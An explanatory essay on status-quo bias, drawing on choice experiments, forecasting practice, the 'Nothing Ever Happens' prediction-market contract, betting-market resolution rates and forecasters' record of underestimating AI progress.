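# Status-Quo Bias and the Base Rate Behind "Nothing Ever Happens"

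## Preferring the status quo and predicting it

Status-quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often, or judge it better, because it is the existing state of affairs. Economists and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mainly by offering people choices in which one option is already in place. Preferring the status quo is easy to confuse with predicting that it will last. Experienced forecasters recommend that prediction as a starting point, because most of the dramatic events that people propose do not occur by their deadline. Internet users express the same observation in the slogan "Nothing Ever Happens". Evidence that people prefer to keep what they have does not, by itself, show that they underestimate how much will change.

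### A choice and a forecast

Suppose Anna inherits a portfolio of shares from an uncle and decides to leave it unchanged, a choice experimenters have also given volunteers. That evening, she estimates on a forecasting site that a certain country has a 5% chance of invading its neighbour by the end of December. Both times, she has favoured the status quo.

Whether she was right to keep the shares depends on her interests: when she will need the money, how large a loss she could bear, what tax she would pay on a sale, and what she could own instead. Keeping them could be a good decision even if they fall next year. The accuracy of her 5% forecast depends on what the army across the border does before the deadline, not on her hopes for peace or her stake in the outcome.

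One of these judgments can therefore be sound when the other is not. Anna may have an excellent reason to keep the shares, such as a tax bill larger than any likely gain from switching, but have estimated the chance of invasion carelessly, without checking how often similar troop build-ups ended in war. Or she may have worked out her 5% carefully, while three-quarters of her wealth is in a mining company that she would never buy today and keeps only because it came to her that way. Keeping the mining shares for that reason is status-quo bias. The careless 5% is a forecasting error, which may have nothing to do with how much she likes the present.

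Anna's decision about the shares depends partly on what she expects them to be worth. Someone who expects too little change will therefore often choose badly, even with no preference for the status quo. But it can make sense to act even when the most likely outcome is no change. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker gives the example of an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth. It will probably miss, but the sensible response is to start preparing at once.

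### The forecasters' rule

Checking a 5% forecast takes a long run of forecasts, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen and no single outcome can show that the forecast was wrong. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) describes the standard test, calibration, as the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. If Anna is well calibrated, about five in every hundred of her 5% events will happen.

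Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Where Superforecasters Start*, quotes an example from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Asked whether the Renzetti family owns a pet, a good forecaster first looks up the share of American households with pets, about 62%, and then adjusts that figure up or down using details about the Renzettis.

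The reference class is obvious for pets but not for Anna's question. Invasions are very rare among all pairs of neighbouring countries in all years, but much more common among pairs where one side has just massed troops on the border. Both are valid base rates, and they would lead her to very different forecasts. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, adds another caution. If 5% of people have red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the past 50 years, 5% would be a reasonable starting point for next year, but governments do not test missiles at random, and current politics could make the real chance very different.

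When there are few or no past cases, some forecasters fall back on a formula. Nuño Sempere, a leading forecaster profiled in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, sometimes uses a Laplace prior. In its simplest form, if something has happened in *s* of the past *n* years, its chance of happening next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An event that has not happened in 50 years still gets a chance of 1/52, or about 2%.

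The status-quo rule is a rough version of the same method. The forecaster starts with a no-change forecast, that the proposed event will not occur by the stated date, and then looks for reasons to move away from it. Tetlock ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. "Most of the time, things don't change," he told the 2015 class, and he put the split in the tournament's last year at about 70 to 30 in favour of the status quo.

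One of the project's volunteers had given the same advice in an October 2012 blog post, *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, which puts "Favor the status quo" first in a list of tools. The post explains that people need this advice because question writers pick subjects that are prominent in the news, and events that come easily to mind seem likelier than they are. One early question was whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before 10 April 2012. Her party was struggling to collect the endorsements it needed, which was some evidence that she might. But the same trouble had kept the party's candidate off the ballot only once before, in 1981, and few people who mount a presidential campaign abandon it before the vote. The volunteer therefore started with a low probability that she would drop out and kept it fairly low.

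Developers have since included the rule in their instructions to AI forecasters. Metaculus, which runs tournaments for forecasting bots, published the prompt its own bots used in spring 2026. The prompt had changed little since 2024. Before giving a probability, each bot had to write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changed, one scenario ending in No and one ending in Yes. The prompt also states that good forecasters put "extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, says the company's public template bot contains the same text. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the same advice, especially for events that require people or organisations to agree.

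It is less clear how much the sentence helps. A bot with this prompt won the tournament in early 2025, but all the company's bots shared the wording, so their rankings mostly reflect differences between the underlying models. Wilson also had software write and select alternative prompts. The best of them scored better than the standard prompt with GPT-4.1 and worse with DeepSeek-R1. The alternatives differed from the standard prompt in many ways, and Wilson scored them by their agreement with the site's human forecasters, before the outcomes were known. Neither the tournament nor Wilson's test isolates the effect of the advice about the status quo.

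The advice is about where to start. A forecaster who treated the status quo as certain would do badly even on Tetlock's figures. The tournament used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. If 30% of the proposed changes occur, a forecaster who gives every one of them 0% scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Answering 30% to everything scores 0.21. A forecaster who does this is perfectly calibrated but knows only the base rate, and lacks the skill of telling which changes will happen. Tetlock calls that skill discrimination, and it is where his best forecasters had their largest advantage.

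The 2012 post also describes cases where the rule failed. Forecasters had to predict whether any government force would take the Somali town of Kismayo before 1 November 2012, and one did. They also had to predict whether the number of Syrian refugees registered with the United Nations would pass 250,000 before April 2013. Several of the volunteer's team-mates gave this a 75% chance when the count was rising by one or two thousand a day, and it passed 250,000 six months early. For the answer to be No, the war or the registrations would have had to stop almost at once. When a quantity is already moving, predicting that it won't reach a threshold can mean predicting an abrupt break in the trend, in which case someone who expects the trend to continue should answer Yes.

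### "Nothing Ever Happens"

The slogan is older than the betting contracts that now carry its name. Know Your Meme's *Nothing Ever Happens* traces it to /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where users had adopted it by July 2014 as the reply to "It's Happening", the board's stock announcement of some great upheaval. In the earliest post on record there, the writer complained of being bored with the world and begged God to make something happen. The writer expected the status quo to last but wanted it to end.

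The phrase became linked with gambling in April 2024. After Iran's defence minister announced that revenge on Israel was coming, a user of X replied with an AI-generated picture of a man betting on "nothing ever happens", according to the Daily Dot. Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles that month, and the user retracted the post with a joke about enormous debts. The betting joke spread anyway, and Know Your Meme's *All In on Nothing Happens* (2024) catalogues the many versions in which a cartoon figure stakes everything on nothing happening.

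People use the phrase to make at least two claims: that a particular event will not happen, and that events that do happen will not matter much. A 2021 4chan post listed the Covid-19 pandemic among the "happenings" that had come to nothing, on the grounds that no significant change had followed. Blockworks' *Why investors should say 'no' more often*, a 2025 financial newsletter, explains that the phrase "isn't meant literally" and refers to how stable markets and daily life remain despite dramatic headlines. This second kind of claim is harder to score than a claim that a specific event will not occur by a specific date, because someone must first decide what counts as mattering.

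Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events by trading contracts, has turned the slogan into claims that can be scored. A contract resolves "Yes" or "No" when the site rules on whether its claim came true, and until then its price is a rough probability. The 2026 contract, *Nothing Ever Happens*, lists 13 events, including Xi Jinping leaving power, the US invading Iran, the Iranian regime falling, Russia invading a NATO country, the US acquiring Greenland, bitcoin reaching either $1 million or $10,000, proof that Jeffrey Epstein is alive, and an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or more. The contract resolves "Yes" and pays holders of "Yes" only if none of the 13 happens during the year.

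The meaning of "nothing" depends on each edition's list of conditions. Accrue's *Nothing Ever Happens* page for the December 2025 edition lists only five, including a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine and a meeting between Putin and Zelenskyy. Another edition, about American military strikes, ran to the end of March 2026. Under Accrue's terms, a single strike on Iran is enough for a No in that edition, while the annual contract requires an invasion.

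Some of the 13 events are close to impossible and others are merely rare. Between 1900 and 2025 the world had five earthquakes of magnitude 9.0 or more, a base rate of about 4% a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that every event on the list has that same 4% chance, and that they are independent, so that one of them happening does not alter the odds of the rest. Each then has a 96% chance of not happening, and the chance that none of them happens is

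0.96 × 0.96 × … (13 times) = 0.96¹³ ≈ 0.59.

A bet against any single event on the list will win 24 times out of 25, but a bet that none of them will happen loses about two times in five. With 17 such events, the chance that none happens is about 50%, and with 50 events it drops to 13%.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues apply the same formula to time in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. If an event has probability *f* in each of *T* independent periods, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ, so a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. They also describe two tempting shortcuts that give wrong answers. For the 13 events, adding the risks gives a 52% chance of at least one, when the true figure is 41%, and averaging them gives 4%, which is far too low. Experiments have repeatedly found that people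 underestimate how quickly small risks accumulate. The slogan encourages that mistake because it applies the confidence that each separate no-change forecast deserves to all of them together.

The 59% figure is correct only if the events are independent, and not all of them are. An American invasion of Iran, for example, would make the fall of its regime much more likely. When events tend to happen in the same year, the chance of "nothing" rises. It would be 96% if all 13 could only happen together, and 48% if no two could happen in the same year.

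In late August 2026 the contract stood at 82% for Yes. A summary on the contract's page attributed this to none of the listed events having happened so far. The price also suggests that none had, because one clear occurrence would have sent it towards zero. The 82% is close to the result of the simple calculation. If 13 independent events each have a 4% yearly risk, spread evenly over the months, the chance that none happens in the last four months of a year is about 84%.

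Caplan, who regularly bets against predicted catastrophes, wrote on Econlib (2015) that disasters do happen, but almost all specific predictions of major disasters fail. A person can hold that view without preferring the present. Still, a preference for the status quo might make people expect too little change. *Status Quo Bias in Users Information Systems (IS) Adoption and Continuance Intentions* (2022), a literature review, gives as one reason people prefer the status quo that it comes to mind more readily than the alternatives. What comes to mind readily also tends to seem probable. The news has the opposite effect because it makes wars and collapses vivid. Anna's 5% could be too low for the first reason or too high for the second.

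## Choice experiments: status-quo bias, loss aversion and omission bias

The question about an inherited portfolio comes from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), which reported the first controlled experiments on the bias. They gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In the neutral wording, the student had inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and had to choose between four investments: shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, Treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the status-quo wording, the student had inherited a portfolio with much of the money already in one of those four, and could move it at no significant cost in tax or fees. The experimenters varied which of the four investments already held that money.

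No student answered more than one version, so the evidence lies in the comparison between groups. Municipal bonds attracted 32% of the students who inherited cash, 47% of those who inherited the bonds and 21% of those who inherited one of the other investments. Only 19 students inherited the bonds, but the same ordering held for 46 of the 66 options tested, across six questions that included a road-safety budget, a job offer and the colour of a new car. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a straight line to all 66:

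share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.177 + 0.83 × its share under the neutral wording.

If two candidates would split the vote evenly when neither held the office, the formula predicts that an incumbent would win by about 59 to 41 (0.177 + 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.592). With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent gets 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%. Samuelson and Zeckhauser offer the election as a metaphor, not as an estimate of the incumbency advantage. Because 0.83 is less than 1, unpopular options gain most from being the status quo. An option that 10% of people would choose under the neutral wording rises to 26%, while one that 90% would choose rises only to 92%.

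The students made imaginary decisions and earned nothing for their answers. The groups were also small. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported. They put four of the questions to Americans online, in two rounds of just over 300 people each. The bias reappeared for the safety budget, the portfolio and the job offer, although for some options, including the shares in both companies, the difference was small enough to be chance. It mostly did not appear for the colour of the car, although the original study had found it for all four colours.

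That pattern raises a doubt about the word "bias", because some of what the questionnaires recorded may be reasonable guesswork about missing information. The effect was strongest for the safety budget, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser had conceded that a student who knew almost nothing about road safety could sensibly keep the existing split, assuming someone had picked it for a reason. A car buyer has no such reason to defer to the colour already on the order, and can change it just by telling the dealer.

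### Health plans at Harvard

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also examined records of real choices. In 1986, 9,185 Harvard employees belonged to eight health plans. Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a long-time favourite, had covered 62% of members in 1980. Someone who keeps a plan for years may like it, so they compared long-standing members with recent arrivals of the same age, who had no existing plan to keep.

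| Age | Chose Blue Cross/Blue Shield: joined 1985–86 | Chose Blue Cross/Blue Shield: joined before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Long-standing members were two to four times as likely to be in the old plan. Only 3.8% of members changed plans between 1985 and 1986, and 3.6% the year after.

Some of the gap may arise because longer-serving employees have good reasons to stay that new colleagues lack, such as a doctor they have seen for fifteen years. In 1985, Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper version of its plan that still let members choose their own doctor, and 466 people moved to it from the standard plan. That was more than the number who changed plans of any kind in either of the next two years. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that members also switched because they already understood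 the cheaper version, whereas comparing several unfamiliar plans was hard work.

Their second set of records, on college teachers' pensions, is weaker evidence of bias. Each year, teachers could change how they divided new contributions between a bond fund and a share fund, free of charge, but only 28% had ever done so. However, new and long-standing members of the same age mostly chose similar splits, so it is hard to show that the long-standing members would have chosen differently if they had started afresh.

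### Losses, gains and the reference point

Psychologists most often explain status-quo bias by loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, measured from a reference point. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory people value an outcome by its distance from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by the total wealth it would leave them with. Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 version, fitted to the choices of 25 graduate students, gives these values:

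a gain of *x* dollars is worth *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* dollars is worth −2.25 × *x*^0.88.

The exponent makes each extra dollar count slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. A person with a coefficient of 1 would weigh losses and gains equally.

Someone with these values would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100, because the gain is worth 57.5 and the loss −129.5, an average of −36. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but this matters little at even odds. The person would accept the bet only if the prize rose to about $250.

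The same arithmetic can keep people in their jobs. Suppose one job has a short commute and another pays more, and a newcomer would rate each advantage at 10 points. Someone who already has the short commute counts the higher pay as a gain of 10 and the lost commute as a loss of 22.5, and stays. Someone in the better-paid job stays for the same reason. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, linked this reasoning to the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than others will pay. In their best-known experiment, people who had just received a mug asked about $7 for it, and people without one offered about $3.

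Estimates of the loss aversion coefficient vary a good deal. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. An earlier analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart covered 17 studies of lotteries with both gains and losses and got 1.31, as cited in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that Yechiam and a colleague reanalysed Brown's data and got 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion. Leaving aside the exponent, a person risking $100 on a coin toss would demand a prize of $196 on the first estimate, $131 on the second and $107 on the third.

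The highest and lowest of those figures come from the same collection of studies. The reanalysis looked at lotteries whose gains and losses were equal in size and came in no particular order. Many experiments offer gains of up to, say, $40 but losses of no more than $20. A $20 loss is then the largest possible loss, while a $20 gain is in the middle of the range, and people may be reacting to that contrast. The evidence for the exponent is stronger. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) found the expected diminishing sensitivity in 812 estimates from 166 papers.

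Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubted from the start that loss aversion fully explained status-quo bias, because they had found the bias in questions that did not describe the options as gains or losses. Two examples were the safety-budget question, whose result has since held up, and the car-colour question, whose result has not.

### Acting and not acting

In the portfolio question and in Harvard's health plans, people kept the status quo by doing nothing. Suppose instead that Anna's broker writes that the firm will sell her uncle's shares on Friday and buy an index fund unless she calls. She will call if she is attached to the shares because she already has them, but she will let the sale go ahead if she dislikes taking action herself.

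Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, used scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted. Their subjects preferred inaction even when it led to change. They also reacted more strongly to a bad outcome when an action had caused it, whether or not that action had preserved the status quo. Ritov and Baron found no status-quo bias in a matching task, in which people typically name the amount that would make two options equally good and nobody has to act. They concluded that the bias in earlier studies was at least partly a bias towards omissions.

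Omission bias in the strict sense is a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov varied the status quo separately from the choice between acting and not acting. Their subjects always judged acting more harshly than not acting when both led to the worse of two outcomes. When both led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. People seem to hold themselves and others more responsible for what they do than for what they allow.

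The Harvard records cannot separate status-quo bias from omission bias, because employees who did nothing kept the same plan. If the university had cancelled every membership each December and made everyone choose again, omission bias would not have favored Blue Cross/Blue Shield. Any remaining preference for it among previous members would have come from attachment, habit or their doctors.

### Inertia without loss aversion

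In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* (2006), Gal argues that loss aversion is unnecessary because people need a motive to change something, and the prospect of being equally well off does not supply one. Exact ties would be rare if preferences were precise, but most people have only a vague idea of what a mug is worth to them. Someone may feel no clear preference between the mug and any sum from $3 to $7. That person will pay no more than $3 to get the mug but will not sell it for less than $7, which is the gap that Kahneman and his colleagues attributed to loss aversion. The same inertia would explain why people refuse even bets, since refusing leaves things as they are.

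Gal tested the idea with a trade in which nobody had anything to lose. He asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and being offered a swap, with negligible effort, for one minted in the other city. More than 85% kept the coin they had. Loss aversion does not predict this, since Kahneman himself said that it should not apply when someone swaps five $1 bills for a $5 bill. Gal's rule also covers default options, so it fits Ritov and Baron's finding that if Anna has no strong view about index funds, she does not pick up the telephone.

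The coin experiment shows that inertia alone can produce a status-quo effect, but not that it produces every such effect. Some results do not fit Gal's account well. He acknowledges that Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes found a gap between buying and selling prices even after they allowed for imprecise preferences. People also rate losses as larger than gains when there is no status quo to keep, which inertia could not explain. In an experiment described in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, most participants refused an even chance to win or lose $50, which inertia could explain, but they also judged the loss to be larger in value than the gain.

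Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviews a later version of the critique and takes a middle position. He thinks the endowment effect and status-quo bias are poor evidence for loss aversion because inertia also explains them. He argues that risky bets may be better evidence, but only under certain conditions, including large enough stakes. Mrkva and colleagues replied in defence of loss aversion in 2020, with a paper whose subtitle calls reports of its death "greatly exaggerated". *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate their work as mixed. The replicators got the same result with the original method, but they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 participants, where gains and losses were symmetrical and in random order.

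Loss aversion therefore looks real for substantial stakes and doubtful for small ones. Status-quo bias exists either way, because people stay put in Gal's account too. The explanations differ on how much people lose by staying. Someone who keeps a plan out of inertia was nearly indifferent and gives up little, whereas a loss-averse person may turn down a clear improvement.

### From choices to expectations

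All these experiments measured what people chose or how they felt about outcomes, and none measured how likely they thought change was. One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions comes close, because it supplied a forecast. Students leased aircraft for a regional airline two years running, with a forecast of business conditions each year, and could change the fleet without charge. In the version designed to give the cleanest test, 87% chose a large fleet when the first year's forecast was good, but only 66% did when the good forecast came in the second year, after they had planned for a bad one. Because the forecast was the same, a preference for the existing fleet would produce this difference. The effect was weaker in the other versions and slightly reversed in one.

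To test whether people underestimate change, an experimenter has to ask them for probabilities and compare their answers with the correct ones. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, did this with 40 people at the University of Chicago. A computer drew coloured balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones, and participants knew this chance. After each ball, they stated the probability that the switch had happened, and accurate answers earned more money. The chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the majority colour made up 60% to 90% of each bin.

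The correct answer depends heavily on those settings. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the chance of a switch was 20% and the bins are 90% one colour, the probability that the switch has happened is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

If the chance was 2% and the bins are split 60 to 40, the same formula gives 3%. Massey and Wu found that people's answers varied far too little between such cases. Participants focused on the balls they saw and paid too little attention to how often the system changed and how reliable a sign each ball was.

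After a blue ball, the typical participant raised their estimate of the probability of a switch by 8.4 percentage points, when the correct increase was 15.8. Participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings, most of all where switches were common and the balls were informative. A red ball was evidence that nothing had changed and should have lowered the typical estimate by 2.8 points, but participants barely changed their estimates. Because they underreacted to both kinds of evidence and had no reason to prefer the red bin, their response to blue balls need not reflect a bias towards the status quo.

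Earlier experiments had found underreaction in some cases and overreaction in others. Massey and Wu build on an explanation by Griffin and Tversky, who found that people respond to how striking the evidence is and neglect how much of it there is. If a coin lands one way 70% of the time and you have to say which way, four heads in five tosses feels more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the first result makes a bias towards heads 93% likely and the second 97%. In Massey and Wu's account, overreaction is most likely where real changes are rare and the signals are noisy. Share prices also show both errors. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) describes prices that move too little after a single piece of news, such as an earnings announcement, and too much after a run of good or bad news.

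Alarming headlines about invasions and coups are noisy signals of rare events. If the laboratory results carry over, forecasters would tend to overestimate the likelihood of such events, and the same error would lead traders to overpay for "Yes". Forecasters would underestimate the likelihood of change where it is frequent and the signs are clear, as when the count of Syrian refugees was climbing by thousands a day.

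Status-quo bias can also affect a forecast's accuracy when the people whose behaviour is being forecast have the bias. In 1986, a forecast that a randomly chosen Harvard employee would keep the same health plan the next year would have been right about 96 times in 100. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that switching would have had to be about ten times as common to bring long-standing members' choices close to those of new ones. At that rate, roughly a third of the no-change forecasts would have failed. Whatever part of the members' reluctance to switch was bias made the no-change forecast more accurate, even if the forecaster didn't share that bias.

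The forecast would have been less accurate in the year the cheaper plan became available, when 8.1% switched. It would also have been a poor predictor of each plan's share of members. Blue Cross/Blue Shield's share fell from 62% in 1980 to 30% in 1986, partly because new employees kept choosing other plans.

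## Forecasting and betting records: how often proposed events happen

Betting sites keep a large record of whether proposed events happened, because nearly every contract eventually resolves. On Polymarket, which runs the 13-event contract, 73.3% of resolved markets had ended in No by April 2026, according to an accuracy page cited in Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*. Much of that figure comes from how the questions are written, rather than from how seldom things change.

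### Why most contracts resolve No

A typical contract names one outcome and a deadline, so a contract on a coup by the end of December resolves No if the coup happens in January. Races with several candidates produce even more No results. If a site lists a separate contract for each of ten presidential candidates, nine will resolve No, even if the winner ends decades of one-party rule.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected 46,282 contracts from 12,403 events on Kalshi, an American betting site. If exactly one contract in each event had paid out, 73% of the contracts would have resolved No. The match with Polymarket's figure is partly coincidence, since some events have a single contract that can resolve No and others have several that resolve Yes.

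The share also varies by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) counted outcomes on both sites up to the end of 2025, and *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) counted how many contracts Polymarket lists per event.

| Subject | Resolved No, Kalshi | Resolved No, Polymarket | Contracts per event, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 76.0% | too few | 7.8 |
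| Politics | 59.8% | 69.3% | 4.1 |
| Sports | 58.7% | 64.7% | 5.0 |
| Crypto | 59.3% | 55.7% | 1.2 |

Across all subjects, 62% of Kalshi's contracts resolved No. Someone who knows only that a question comes from a betting site could therefore start with a 62% or 73% chance of No, depending on the site.

How often proposed events happen depends on their deadlines as much as their subjects. Suppose that a type of event has a 3% chance of happening each month. If a site lists only one-month contracts on such events, 97% of them will resolve No, compared with 69% on a site that lists one-year contracts, even though the events are equally common. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (a title for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments), gives AI a 2% chance of solving,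 or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, a 40% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes.

A No resolution can also mean that something changed. A contract on whether a president will still be in office in December resolves No if the president leaves before then.

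### The always-No bot

In April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, released a trading bot called Nothing Ever Happens, which buys only No. His stated reason was that 73.4% of markets resolve No.

A No contract pays $1 if the event does not happen. Someone who buys at 73 cents and wins 73% of the time breaks even. With the same win rate, a buyer loses two cents per contract on average at 75 cents and gains eight at 65 cents. Crispin acknowledged that the bot had to buy below 73 cents. He set a ceiling of 65 cents and had it look for new markets where No cost closer to 50 cents.

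The 73% figure is an average over all markets, but the bot buys only where No is cheap, which is where other traders think the event fairly likely. If they are right, a No bought at 65 cents wins 65% of the time and the bot makes nothing. It profits only if traders in those markets overestimate the chance that the event will happen. Protos described the bot as losing money, but the only balance it reported was a portfolio of $2,859, held mostly for demonstration, which is too little evidence to show whether the strategy works.

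### Whether traders overpay for change

Larger studies can test the assumption behind the bot. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that traders systematically bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Yes was therefore too expensive, whereas it would be too cheap if traders expected too little change. The Yes buyers' losses go to market makers, who post prices and take the other side of people's bets, and help to cover what market makers lose to better-informed traders. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports a similar error on a site that uses its own currency, mana, where market prices overstate how often people achieve their own goals.

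Most other research sorts contracts by price instead of by side, to test for favourite–longshot bias, in which longshots (contracts with low prices) return less than contracts on likely outcomes. Bürgi and colleagues found a strong bias of this kind on Kalshi, where buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Buyers of 5-cent contracts break even if one in 20 pays out, and lose 60% if only one in 50 does.

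These results are weaker evidence about change than they seem, because a longshot can be a bet on either Yes or No. When Yes costs 92 cents, No costs about 8, and both studies of this bias count that No as a longshot. If the event is a new law taking effect, a buyer who overpays for No is overpaying to bet on the status quo.

On Polymarket, the average return on longshots depends on how it is calculated. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied longshots, defined as purchases below 10 cents, in a dataset of 588 million trades. Longshots lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when related contracts were grouped by event and every event counted equally. For example, if one event has nine contracts whose longshots lose 10% each, and another has a single contract whose longshots gain 20%, the average is a 7% loss across contracts but a 5% gain across events. The Polymarket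 averages differ because longshots did worse in events with many contracts. Weighted by money spent, longshots lost 19.3%, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be a gain.

The evidence for betting on no change is stronger in politics. Political longshots lost 16.3% when contracts were weighted equally and 46.2% when they were weighted by money spent, and both losses were too large to be chance. Sports longshots showed no clear loss. Political contracts priced at 90 cents or more earned between 1.0% and 1.4% before fees. Le also found that political prices stay too close to 50%. A week before it resolves, a political contract at 70 cents corresponds to a real chance of about 83%, and by the same formula one at 30 cents corresponds to about 17%.

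Longshot bets usually lose, but those on military events are an exception. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted any bet at 35 cents or less as a longshot. These bets won 14% of the time overall and 25% in politics, but 52% in military and defence markets. The successes rose sharply just before the markets resolved. Some buyers may have had inside information, and others may have read the news quickly. Either way, anyone who routinely bets against air strikes will sometimes be trading with people who know that one is coming.

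Traders can also overpay for Yes without overestimating its chances. A trader may pay 8 cents for what they know is a 4% chance because they enjoy the prospect of a big win, much as people buy lottery tickets. Bürgi and colleagues, however, could reproduce Kalshi's prices by assuming that traders disagree somewhat and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that their own data are not enough to identify one explanation. Prices therefore provide some evidence, mainly on Kalshi and in politics, that people overestimate the chance of dramatic change, and almost no evidence that they underestimate it.

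### The record on AI

Forecasts of AI have mostly been wrong in the other direction. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, which also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four concerned AI milestones: results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

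| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on the same technology improving quickly, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. The same people expected too much change elsewhere, which a general attachment to the status quo would not produce. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Green hydrogen also stayed more expensive than either group predicted.

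In an earlier contest, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Scores on MATH and other tests landed at the far upper end of the range forecasters thought possible. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept guessing too low.

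The pattern continued after 2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

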